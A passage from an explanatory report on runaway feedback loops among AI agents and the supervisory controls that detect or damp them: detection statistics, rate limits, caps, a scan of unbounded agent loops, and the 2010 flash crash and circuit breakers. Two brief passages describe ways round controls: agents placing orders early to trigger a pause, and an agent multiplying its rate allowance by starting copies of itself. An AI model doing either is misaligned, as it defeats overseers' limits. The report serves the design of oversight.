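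| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's costs in the game were on average 33 percent lower than those of student teams, and untrained Qwen-3's were 77 percent lower. But GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, even though the game hadn't changed.

Long and colleagues then kept customer demand at 4 units every week. With Qwen-3 agents, orders still differed between runs. The differences were small at the retailer and larger further up the chain, and they tended to grow over the weeks. Because demand was constant, the differences must have started as random variation in the agents' decisions, which the chain then amplified.

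In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a likely mechanism in a similar game with DeepSeek and GPT models. Each of six line-ups played 32 games of 20 rounds, with customer demand varying randomly between 0 and 8. The agents gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose an agent is 10 cases short and orders 10 extra. A week later nothing has arrived, so it orders another 10. When both deliveries come, it has 10 cases too many and cuts its next order, so its supplier sees demand jump and then collapse. The delayed queue in the previous section overshot in the same way, but these agents could have kept track of their own orders.

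When all four agents were of the same kind, the variance of orders rose by 74 to 82 percent along the chain. In the same game, a simple rule that bases orders on recent demand and counts beer already on its way produced no significant amplification. Large swings therefore depend on how the agents decide as well as on the structure of the chain.

Giving only one agent a stronger reasoning model doesn't necessarily help the supply chain as a whole. When Jiang and colleagues did this at any position above the retailer, the upgraded agent's own costs fell but the chain's total costs rose.

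Each stage of the supply chain has its own feedback loop, in which today's order changes the stock some weeks later and that stock then affects a new order. The growth in order swings from retailer to factory is not a feedback loop, because orders travel up the chain in one direction and each stage adds to the swing. Growth over time at a single stage is better evidence of a loop, but it doesn't prove that the loop gain is above 1. If 90 percent of each week's deviation carried over to the next week, and the agent added a new random error of the same typical size every week, the variance would grow about fivefold and then level off. The experiments show delayed feedback that enlarges errors, which can be costly within 25 weeks, but they don't show growth without limit.

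Long and colleagues tried several remedies. They first had the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer, but orders still varied widely between runs. They conclude that the model lacks a sound ordering rule, so extra answers mostly repeat the same mistake. A spending limit for each agent worked better for the weaker models, cutting costs by 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, but by only 3 percent for Qwen-3.

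Long and colleagues halved the relative variation between runs, as the table shows, by training one shared Qwen-3 model on the experience of all four positions in simulated games. When they instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, extreme orders remained.

The two studies got different results from sharing information. In the games of Jiang and colleagues, showing every agent the others' stock and unfilled orders reduced the variance of orders in all four uniform teams, in one case from an average of 39 to 20. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock data helped little and often made the swings worse, while sharing only the current customer demand reduced costs for every model. The studies used different models and demand patterns, either of which could explain the difference. A supervisor sharing data to calm a supply chain would have to test which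 data help its own agents.

### Simulated and deployed agents

All of these results come from simulations. Firms can use the same models today, but the customers, goods and money were not real.

Agents already negotiate in real markets. Liang and Xu mention that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Project Deal, a demonstration they also mention, Anthropic employees' agents traded the employees' belongings with no person approving each deal. Liang and Xu report no runaway loop in either case, and the other four studies report none among deployed agents. This is weak evidence that such loops are rare, because all five studies ran simulations and none examined the records of deployed systems.

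Deployed agents also work under controls that the experiments mostly left out. To see how the models behave without them, Liang and Xu omitted the approval rules, cost checks and human sign-off that surround commercial negotiating agents. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which an agent prepares a price change and a person approves it. If a person has to approve every change, a loop that could run once a second may run only a few times a day. Karten and colleagues, however, expect the failures to be worse in real markets, because their simulation leaves out complications such as shifts in demand that hit many firms at once.

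The Amazon booksellers are still a clearer real-market example than anything in these studies, but their programs followed fixed rules. The nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos* involved language models, although a person started it on purpose.

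## How can a supervisor tell a runaway loop from ordinary activity?

In the beer game, the factory knows only what the distributor orders, while a supervisor of the whole chain can also know what customers buy. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, derived a formula for the value of that extra knowledge by working out how the variance of orders grows from stage to stage under one common ordering rule. They explain the result at more length in a companion chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*. The stages in their model simply follow the rule and are not AI agents.

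Each stage forecasts demand as the average of the last $p$ periods and aims to hold enough stock to cover that forecast for a lead time of $L$ periods. One extra sale raises the average by $1/p$ and the stock target by $L/p$, so the stage orders $1 + L/p$ extra units. When that sale drops out of the average $p$ periods later, the stage orders $L/p$ fewer. If customer demand varies independently from one period to the next, the variance of the stage's orders is therefore at least $(1+L/p)^2 + (L/p)^2$ times the variance of demand, which is the same as

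$$1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

If each stage sees only the orders from the stage below, these factors multiply along the chain. If the retailer shares its sales data with every stage, the expression applies once, using the total lead time up to that stage. The table gives the lower bounds for $L = 2$ and $p = 8$, as multiples of the variance of customer demand.

| Orders placed by | Sales data not shared | Sales data shared |
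|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wholesaler | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Distributor | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Factory | 7.0 | 5.0 |

The benefit of sharing is larger than it appears in the bottom row. If the stages keep no safety stock that varies with their forecast errors, 5.0 is exact, but 7.0 is still only a minimum. Applying the same rule at all four stages gives 10.1 instead of 7.0.

Sharing data still leaves a fivefold increase, because every stage keeps revising its forecast and multiplies each revision by the lead time. In this example, a longer average reduces the increase more. With $p = 16$ and no sharing, the factory's figure is 3.1, though the stages then take longer to notice a real change in demand. *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a supply chain with stochastic lead time* (Kim, Chatfield and colleagues) extends the analysis to lead times that vary at random. Language-model agents need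 not follow a forecasting rule like this one, which may be why sharing stock data made the swings worse in some of Long and colleagues' games.

The supervisor has the advantage of being able to compare the two ends of the supply chain. A jump in orders to the factory is ordinary demand if customers' purchases have jumped too, but if purchases haven't changed, the chain itself has produced the jump.

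A supervisor should monitor more than the group's total, because swings by individual agents can cancel out. Suppose one agent's orders alternate between 150 and 50 units while another's alternate between 50 and 150. The total is 200 every time, even though each agent's orders swing by 100 units. A supervisor can check for this by dividing the variance of the total by the sum of the agents' individual variances. The ratio is 0 for these two agents, about 1 for agents that act independently, and $N$ for $N$ identical agents that move in step.

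### Levels and growth rates

The simplest alarm goes off when a quantity crosses a fixed threshold, such as a price of 1,000 dollars. If the two Amazon booksellers had started at 100 dollars, their price would have crossed this threshold in the tenth round. But a real shortage could also push a price above 1,000 dollars, and a threshold high enough to allow for shortages gives a loop more time to grow.

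A growth-rate threshold reacts sooner. The booksellers' price would have risen from 100 to 126.8, 160.8 and 203.9 dollars, in steps of 26.8, 34.0 and 43.1. Each step is 1.268 times the one before, so three prices are enough for a first estimate of the loop gain. After a single piece of news, the price might jump from 100 to 150 and stay there, which gives a ratio of zero. The shared service that received 140 requests one minute and 60 the next has a ratio of −1, and the minus sign indicates overshoot.

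Real prices also move at random, so a supervisor would need to average many such ratios, which uses up the time the method was supposed to save. Very slow loops are hard to catch this way too. With the earlier 0.2 percent markup, the price rises by about 0.03 percent a round, which is easy to mistake for no growth. A level threshold would eventually catch that loop, so a supervisor has good reason to use both methods.

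### Who moves with whom, and who answers whom

When agents start reacting to each other, their actions often become correlated. The variance ratio detects this well in a large group. If the agents are equally variable and the average correlation between pairs is $\rho$, the ratio is $1 + (N-1)\rho$. For 100 agents with an average correlation of only 0.05, it is about 6. A supervisor who looked at only one pair would need roughly 1,600 observations to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero.

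*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews cases from other fields in which the parts of a system became more correlated around an abrupt change. Nerve cells can begin to fire more in step up to 25 minutes before an epileptic seizure, and the returns of different shares become more correlated in a falling market.

Agents' activity can also be correlated without a loop. A hundred purchasing agents will all order more on a Monday morning without reacting to one another. A supervisor can compare one Monday with other Mondays, or it can hold one agent's orders constant for a while and check whether the others' orders change. The second test gives better evidence because it intervenes in the suspected loop, but the agent loses some business.

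A different approach is to draw a graph with an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second responds to the first. Feedback between agents requires a cycle in this graph, a path of arrows that leads back to where it started. A graph of the orders in the beer game has no cycles. A computer can check a graph for cycles very quickly, even with thousands of agents.

An ordinary negotiation is also a loop, since the buyer and seller keep answering each other, so a supervisor has to look at what happens in each round. It can count the rounds, which is the natural test for a negotiation that never ends, or estimate how much a change grows from one round to the next. In the negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, an alarm at ten rounds would rarely have interrupted a deal that was about to close.

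A graph drawn from messages can also miss a loop. The Amazon booksellers' pricing programs never sent each other messages, but each read the other's price from a public page. To include such links, the supervisor needs to know what each agent reads as well as which agents it messages.

### Warnings before the loop runs away

All the methods so far detect a loop that is already growing. Scheffer and colleagues describe signs that can appear while a system is still stable. As a system nears the point where it loses stability, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect they call *critical slowing down*.

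Suppose that a fraction $a$ of any deviation is left after each round, and that a new random shock with variance $\sigma^2$ arrives every round. The correlation between one round's deviation and the next (the *autocorrelation*) is then $a$, and the variance of the deviations is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}.$$

| Fraction left after a round | Rounds until a deviation halves | Variance, as a multiple of one shock's |
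|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

If a deviation persists only because the agents pass it round the loop, $a$ is the loop gain. A supervisor can then use the autocorrelation of ordinary fluctuations to estimate the gain before it reaches 1. Swings that take longer and longer to fade after each disturbance are a related warning sign that the group is close to oscillating.

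Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, all of which followed a significant rise in autocorrelation. In one recording of brain activity, the variance rose minutes before a seizure. The signals are less consistent in financial markets, where some abrupt changes follow a rise in volatility and others follow an unusual calm. Traders who discover a reliable pattern also tend to remove it by trading on it.

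The method needs a lot of data. The standard error of an estimated autocorrelation $a$ after $T$ rounds is approximately $\sqrt{(1-a^2)/T}$. At $a = 0.9$, that is 0.044 after 100 rounds, so a supervisor could hardly distinguish 0.9 from 0.95. After 1,000 rounds it is 0.014, which is small enough to distinguish them. Collecting 1,000 rounds takes 17 minutes if agents act every second, but almost three years if they reprice once a day.

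A more basic problem with evidence like the eight climate records is that researchers picked those records because an abrupt change had occurred. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, tested how this kind of selection affects the statistics. They simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size, and kept living conditions constant so that the populations were not losing stability. By chance, 266 of them collapsed anyway. In many of these, variance and autocorrelation rose much more before the collapse than in a typical run of the same model.

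A population can reach the critical size by chance only if it has a run of bad luck. Several steps in the same direction look like high autocorrelation, and they carry the population far from its usual size, which raises the variance. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large excursion can produce both signals, including one from which the system recovers. A chance cluster of large orders could likewise set off a supervisor's alarm even though the agents have not become less stable.

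Boettiger and Hastings argue that the alarm was wrong even though the populations did collapse, because at the time of the warning the populations still had a strong tendency to return to normal, which made recovery the likely outcome.

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) makes two further criticisms. Analysts usually calculate the variance in a moving window, and the choice of window length can change the result. Successive windows also share most of their data, so a standard trend test, which assumes independent values, will find a "significant" trend in any long enough record. Boettiger and Hastings prefer to fit two models to the data, one with constant stability and one with gradually declining stability. They then simulate both many times to find out how often the comparison raises a false alarm or misses a real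 decline. A model-based estimate of this kind found no false trend in any of the 266 collapses, though they warn that it could still have the same bias.

Missed warnings may be the larger problem for a supervisor of AI agents. Critical slowing down gives a warning only if stability declines gradually, as Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a firm installs a new model overnight and the loop gain goes from 0.8 to 1.2, there is no gradual decline to detect. A better test then, which they also describe, is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. After each update, a supervisor could change one agent's order by 1 percent and see how long the effect lasts.

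### How many further messages does each message trigger?

A supervisor can also measure how much of the group's activity the group itself has caused. Statisticians do this with a *Hawkes process*, a model that seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i < t} \phi(t - t_i),$$

where $\mu$ is the rate of events that come from outside, and $\phi$ describes how much an earlier event at time $t_i$ raises the present rate. The total area under $\phi$ is the branching ratio $n$, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

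If $n$ is below 1, one outside event triggers $n$ events on average, these trigger $n^2$, and so on. Counting the outside event itself, the whole family has

$$1 + n + n^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

members. That is 5 events at $n = 0.8$ and 20 at $n = 0.95$. Above 1, a single event can set off a family that never ends.

Estimating $n$, the average number of further messages each message directly triggers, helps a supervisor distinguish heavy but stable activity from activity close to a runaway loop. The average message rate is $\mu/(1-n)$, where $\mu$ is the rate of outside events. A group that exchanges 200 messages a minute could be responding to 40 outside events a minute with $n = 0.8$, or to only 10 with $n = 0.95$. An alarm based on message rate would treat both cases the same. If $n$ rises by 0.04, however, the rate increases to 250 messages a minute in the first case and 1,000 in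 the second.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the method to futures on the S&P 500 share index, counting each change in the mid-price (halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell) as an event. They compared two sharp falls in 2010. On 27 April, prices fell after a rating agency downgraded Greek and Portuguese debt, and the estimated $n$ hardly changed. On 6 May, the day of the flash crash, the price drop and trading volume were similar, but $n$ rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. At 14:30 that day, a quarter of an hour before the peak, the trading rate was still similar to that of 27 April, but $n$ had already risen above the 95th percentile of its usual range.

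This result rests on two days that Filimonov and Sornette chose because prices had fallen. One reading in twenty lies above the 95th percentile by definition. They calculated $n$ every five minutes, so a trading day of six and three-quarter hours would have about four such readings even without a crash.

The absolute value of $n$ has been hard to estimate. Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes and found that $n$ rose from about 0.3 around 1998 to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, which they linked to the growth of algorithmic trading. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that $n$ stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, with no rise.

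Hardiman and colleagues argue that short windows leave out reactions that take hours or days. To show this, they simulated markets in which $n$ was always exactly 1 and only the speed of the fastest reactions increased. When they analysed the simulated data with half-hour windows and Filimonov and Sornette's assumptions, their estimates of $n$ were below 1 and rose over the years, much as Filimonov and Sornette had found. They left open whether $n$ could be used to warn of flash crashes.

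In their reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), Filimonov and Sornette argue that long windows cause the opposite error. A two-month period mixes quiet and busy times, and fitting the model to the whole period makes the busy times look like events triggering each other. They showed that the estimate of $n$ can be close to 1 even for a mixture of purely independent events, where the true value is 0. A later paper by Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, listed in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024), still has "rejecting criticality" in its title.

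A simple estimator makes this error easy to reproduce. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, introduced a method that needs no assumption about the shape of $\phi$. The supervisor counts the events in many long windows and calculates

$$n \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{variance}}}.$$

Suppose agents never respond to each other but send about 100 messages in a quiet hour and 300 in a busy one. If half the hours are busy, the mean is 200 and the variance about 10,200, so the estimate is 0.86. The daily rhythm alone makes a group with no feedback look close to running away.

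A supervisor of message-passing agents may avoid much of this dispute. Market data don't record which trade caused which price change, so analysts have to infer it from timing. A messaging system can require every message to name the one it answers, so the supervisor can count replies directly. It still has to infer what prompted a message when agents respond to a shared price or to several messages at once.

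Even a perfect estimate of $n$ leaves out the size of events. In the warehouse auction, each bid triggers one further bid, so $n$ is 1 whether the agents raise the price by 10 percent or repeat the same offer forever. The branching ratio works well for detecting floods of messages and endless exchanges, but a supervisor also needs to measure how much the bids grow to detect escalation.

### False alarms and the time left to act

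A test that runs every second runs 86,400 times a day. If it has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it gives about 86 false alarms a day. Suppose a real runaway happens once a week and the test always catches it. Then only about one alarm in 600 is real, and a person who has to check every alarm will probably stop taking them seriously. If a program instead pauses the agents for a minute after every alarm, they lose almost an hour and a half each day.

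Waiting for three alarms in a row delays the supervisor's response and does little to reduce false alarms when the test uses a moving window, because windows one second apart share most of their data. If the readings were independent, the wait would reduce false alarms to about one in 32 years. But if a false alarm has a 90 percent chance of continuing into the next second, the 86 false alarms a day come in about nine bursts. Seven of those bursts last three seconds or more, so they would still pass the check.

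How long it can afford to wait depends on the loop gain. A disturbance that grows by a factor $g$ each round reaches $M$ times its original size after

$$\frac{\ln M}{\ln g}$$

rounds. At $g = 1.27$, roughly the booksellers' rate, it reaches 100 times its size in about 19 rounds. At 1.05 it takes 94 rounds, and at 2 fewer than seven.

If the group can tolerate a disturbance of at most 100 times its original size, the supervisor has those 19 rounds to notice it, decide what to do, and wait for the intervention to take effect. With rounds of five seconds, that is 96 seconds. Random variation might hide the disturbance until it is ten times its original size, by which point half the time has gone. If the test then needs five more readings, one per round, and a command takes two rounds to reach the agents, fewer than three rounds are left. A person who needs five minutes to read the alert would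 be too late to intervene.

Estimating an autocorrelation took about 1,000 rounds, which is too slow to catch a loop that is already growing at this rate. The method is more useful while the agents are still stable, for deciding how tight their limits should be. Once a loop is running away, the supervisor has to rely on a quick test of level or growth, and it can limit the harm from errors by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. A sensitive test might only lead the supervisor to check more often, while stopping any agent's work would require a stricter test.

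### Measurements on language-model agents

There is little published evidence on how well these detectors work for language-model agents. None of the experiments described earlier tested an alarm. The closest was Jiang and colleagues' measurement of order variance, which can grow without a loop.

Research on trading agents has focused on other questions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies, including 80 of systems whose trading decisions researchers had evaluated in backtests, simulations or live markets. It counts how many of the 80 kept training and test periods properly separate, included trading costs, accounted for assets that had dropped out of the market, and specified how orders were carried out. These practices make tests more realistic, but they don't measure how strongly one agent's trading responds to another's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced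 AI* lists the monitoring of destabilising dynamics as a research direction.

The experiments would be easier to do with AI agents than with lakes or stock markets, because an operator can run the same group repeatedly. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with replicates avoid the selection problem. An operator could run a group many times with harmless instructions and many times with an instruction to outbid the rival by 10 percent, then count how often each detector gave an alarm. The test would need many harmless runs, because even if the true false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent per run, there is a better than one-in-three chance that 1,000 runs will produce no false alarms.

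## How well do rate limits and pauses stop a loop?

A rate limit is in force before anything goes wrong, so it slows a runaway loop even if every detector misses it. A pause stops the loop, but it needs a trigger and, later, a decision to restart. Neither changes how strongly the agents respond to each other. Stock markets and internet routers have used pauses for decades, and badly designed ones have sometimes made things worse.

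### How a token bucket works

Software often enforces a rate limit with a *token bucket*. Suppose an agent may make 10 calls a minute to a service. The supervisor keeps a counter for that agent, the bucket, which starts with 10 tokens and never holds more. Every six seconds the supervisor adds one token if there is room. Each call uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the supervisor refuses a new call or holds it until the next token arrives.

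The refill rate controls the long-run average, while the size of the bucket controls the largest burst. With a bucket of size $b$ and a refill rate of $r$ tokens a minute, an agent can make at most

$$b + rt$$

calls in any period of $t$ minutes. An agent with a full bucket of 10 can therefore make 20 calls in the next minute, twice the nominal limit. A bucket that holds only one token brings the maximum down to 11, but then the agent can't make two calls in quick succession.

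A held call takes effect later, when the information behind it is older. In a loop that already overshoots because of delay, the added delay can make the swings larger. Refusing the call avoids that problem, but the agent will probably try again, so the supervisor has to limit retries too.

A limit on each agent doesn't protect a service that the agents share. If 100 agents each keep to 10 calls a minute, together they make 1,000, and if all their buckets are full, they can make those calls in one second. If the service can handle only 200 calls a minute, cutting each agent's allowance to 2 would keep the total within that limit, but when only five agents were working, they could make just 10 calls a minute between them. A better design adds a second bucket for the whole group, which refills at 200 tokens a minute, and requires a token from both buckets for every call. The group's bucket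 protects the service, and the individual buckets stop one busy agent from using up the others' share. An agent that can start copies of itself must share its bucket with them, or it can multiply its allowance.

### A slower climb with the same gain

A supervisor can also limit the size of each change. The table compares a cap of 5 dollars a round with one of 5 percent a round, for a loop that starts at a price of 35 dollars. Without a cap, the loop multiplies the price by 1.27 each round, roughly the rate of the two Amazon booksellers.

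| Round | No cap | At most $5 a round | At most 5 percent a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35 | $35 | $35 |
| 10 | $382 | $85 | $57 |
| 20 | $4,170 | $135 | $93 |
| 100 | about $840 billion | $535 | $4,603 |

The price is still rising under both caps. After 20 rounds, the 5-dollar cap has held it to 135 dollars, but without the cap the agents would raise it by another 36 dollars in the next round. The cap slows the rise but doesn't change the agents' rules, which still have a loop gain of 1.27. The percentage cap allows smaller raises at first, but they grow with the price. The price passes 4,000 dollars in round 98 under the percentage cap, while the fixed cap delays this until round 793.

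The extra time helps only if somebody uses it. Suppose serious harm begins at a price of 500 dollars and each round takes five seconds. Without a cap, the price passes 500 dollars in 12 rounds, or one minute. With the 5-dollar cap, it takes 93 rounds, or almost eight minutes, which is enough for a person who needs five minutes to read an alert.

A cap can also hide the loop from a detector. When the cap holds every step to 5 dollars, the ratio of each step to the previous one is 1 instead of 1.27, so the climb looks like an ordinary trend. The supervisor should therefore record both the price each agent requested and the price it was allowed. An agent that hits the cap in every round is itself a warning sign.

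The same cap slows useful changes. If costs really rise by 25 dollars, the price takes five rounds to follow. If the price has climbed to 135 dollars by mistake, it takes 20 rounds to return to normal, unless the supervisor caps only moves away from the normal price.

### Caps on turns, retries and spending

A cap on the total number of turns or retries ends a loop, whatever its gain. But these caps multiply when one loop sits inside another. For example, an agent may be allowed 10 turns and three tries of a tool in each turn, with every try starting a second agent that has 10 turns of its own. A single request can then lead to 300 turns by the second agent, even though each cap looks reasonable on its own.

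A spending cap for the whole request avoids this, provided the supervisor charges every agent's calls to the same account. But the cap doesn't restrain activity that costs nothing, such as the booksellers' price rises. It can also stop a task halfway, for instance after an agent has placed a duplicate order but before it has cancelled it. The supervisor therefore needs to reserve some of the budget for cleanup.

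Popular software frameworks for building agents already offer such caps. *When Agents Do Not Stop*, the July 2026 study that scanned 6,549 agent projects, looked for programs that omit or misplace them. The scanner first translates each project's Python code into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls and stored messages, because each framework expresses these differently. It then graphs which steps can lead to which and finds groups in which the program can reach any step from any other. It keeps the groups that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to stored data.

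For each of these groups, the scanner looks for a limit that covers the whole repeated path. A turn limit on an inner agent isn't enough if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count either. A sample assistant published by NVIDIA asks the model again whenever the model's answer is empty, and adds the new request to the message history. If the model kept returning empty answers, the loop would continue and each call would be longer than the last.

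The scanner found 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers read the code behind these and confirmed 68 loops without an effective bound, in 47 projects (0.7 percent of the total).

| Framework | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 23 | 16 |
| AutoGen AgentChat | 22 | 15 |
| LlamaIndex | 6 | 2 |
| LangChain AgentExecutor | 5 | 3 |
| CrewAI | 4 | 4 |
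| OpenAI Agents SDK | 4 | 3 |
| Google ADK | 3 | 3 |
| Semantic Kernel | 1 | 1 |

These counts don't rank the frameworks by risk, since a framework with more users will also have more faulty projects. Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. Another 14 cases were multi-agent conversations with no turn limit, the pattern closest to an endless negotiation.

The true number is higher, because the researchers confirmed seven loops that the scanner had missed when they checked alerts from two other detection methods. The method also does not flag agents that stay within their limits but make no progress, such as two bargaining agents stalled under a cap of 1,000 turns. The researchers read the programs' code but did not run it, so they showed that these loops could continue forever, not that any had.

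People who check agent programs disagree about what counts as a bound. *λ_A* (2026) analysed 663 agent configurations from GitHub and lists six ways agent programs end, including a cap on iterations, used in 86 of the configurations, and a test for a closing phrase in the model's output. Its automatic check flags a group chat only if the chat has no turn cap, round cap or test for a closing message. The stricter standard in *When Agents Do Not Stop* is safer for a supervisor, because a model may never write the closing phrase.

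### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known pause in a runaway market lasted five seconds, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Staff at two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the market, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 percent. Offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly 6 billion dollars in the early morning to 2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to hedge its shareholdings. The last time it sold on this scale, it used some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used a program that was set to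 sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes.

The 9 percent target was a kind of rate limit, but the amount of selling it allowed grew with the activity it was supposed to limit. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade body, E-Mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times its average level, so the program could sell ten times as fast as in an average half-hour.

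High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much, probably bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the fund's program responded to the rising volume by selling faster. If each contract the program sold led to $m$ contracts of trading in the next minute, it would then sell another $0.09m$, so this loop had a gain above 1 whenever $m$ was above about 11. The value of $m$ is unknown, but contracts were changing hands rapidly. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings.

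The price fell by about 3 percent in the four minutes to 2:45 and by another 1.7 percent in about the next 15 seconds. By then, offers to buy had shrunk to 58 million dollars, less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

High-frequency traders did not have to behave unusually for this to happen. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed every E-Mini trade from the day of the crash and the three days before, and found that the relation between these traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the earlier days.

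At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that this safeguard acts when a cascade of orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which for the E-Mini was 6 index points either way. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a single reopening price by auction, as it does at the start of each day.

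Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund was still selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51.

A second crisis then hit individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that paused automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy stopped at about the same time, while sell orders kept arriving. Some of these orders could be matched only with placeholder quotes, which market makers post far from the current price when they are obliged to quote but don't want to trade. Some shares sold for as little as a penny and others for as much as 100,000 dollars. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made at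 prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the five-second pause with the rally. It has an interest in saying so, but the SEC–CFTC report also treats the pause as evidence that stopping a market can work. The timing fits that explanation. The fund also kept selling after the pause, which suggests that the pause interrupted the traders' reactions to each other and didn't merely coincide with the end of the original sale.

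The price might also have recovered without the pause. A safeguard that acts only after an extreme fall will often come just before a recovery, whether it helps or not, because by then the price is low enough to attract buyers. Most individual shares were also back near normal prices by about 3:00, although the market-wide circuit breakers had never triggered. The gap between buying and selling prices in the E-Mini soon returned to normal after the pause, but FIA reports that the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before. The pause probably broke the cascade, but it didn't restore the market's ability to absorb another large sale. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee to the two regulators thought five seconds had worked well that day but could be too short after major news.

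The SEC and the exchanges responded by testing circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price has moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes. SEC staff also planned to consider a rule that would block trades outside a set price range and let the rest continue. Such a rule is the same kind of control as disabling acceptances above 120 euros and letting the agents keep haggling.

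### When traders see a pause coming

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 that paused share trading after a 5 percent move. MIT Sloan reports that it triggered on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, analyses those two days, 4 and 7 January.

The US equivalent dates from 1988 and triggered only once before 2020, in October 1997, according to IEX, a US stock exchange. Its first threshold is now 7 percent. If daily changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent, a fall of at least 5 percent would happen about once in 161 trading days, and a fall of at least 7 percent about once in 17 years. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but a small change in the threshold can still make a large difference to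 the number of pauses.

The right threshold also depends on how volatile the market is. If turmoil doubles the standard deviation to 4 percent, a fall of 7 percent comes about once in 25 trading days. By 23 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the US breaker had triggered four times that year, according to Shearman's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). Hui Chen, a finance researcher at MIT, asked whether so many pauses were necessary when the market was responding to a real shock. A breaker that measures only the price responds the same way to a real shock and a runaway loop.

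A more serious problem is that a breaker can change behaviour before it triggers. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in a theoretical model that traders who expect a pause bring their trades forward, which can make price movements larger. If a market falls towards the threshold, someone who planned to sell tomorrow has a reason to sell now, and each early sale brings the pause closer and gives others more reason to sell, so the breaker itself creates a positive-feedback loop.

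In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) describe a "magnet effect". In their model, price swings and trading activity rise sharply as the market approaches the threshold for a pause, which makes the pause more likely. They report that market data support these predictions. In an earlier version of their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), they add that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

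China's experience fits the magnet effect but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen on those two days without a breaker. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) still calls circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied".

AI agents could also produce a magnet effect if they know the threshold. Suppose 50 purchasing agents share a supplier, and a supervisor stops all orders once they reach 120 in a minute. At 110 orders, just ten agents each placing one order early would trigger the pause. Agents with fixed rules that ignore the threshold wouldn't do this. A language-model agent might, but the evidence so far comes from human traders and theoretical models.

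One remedy is to trigger the pause on volatility instead of the price level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, also in a theoretical model, that this weakens the magnet effect.

### A penalty for the wrong events

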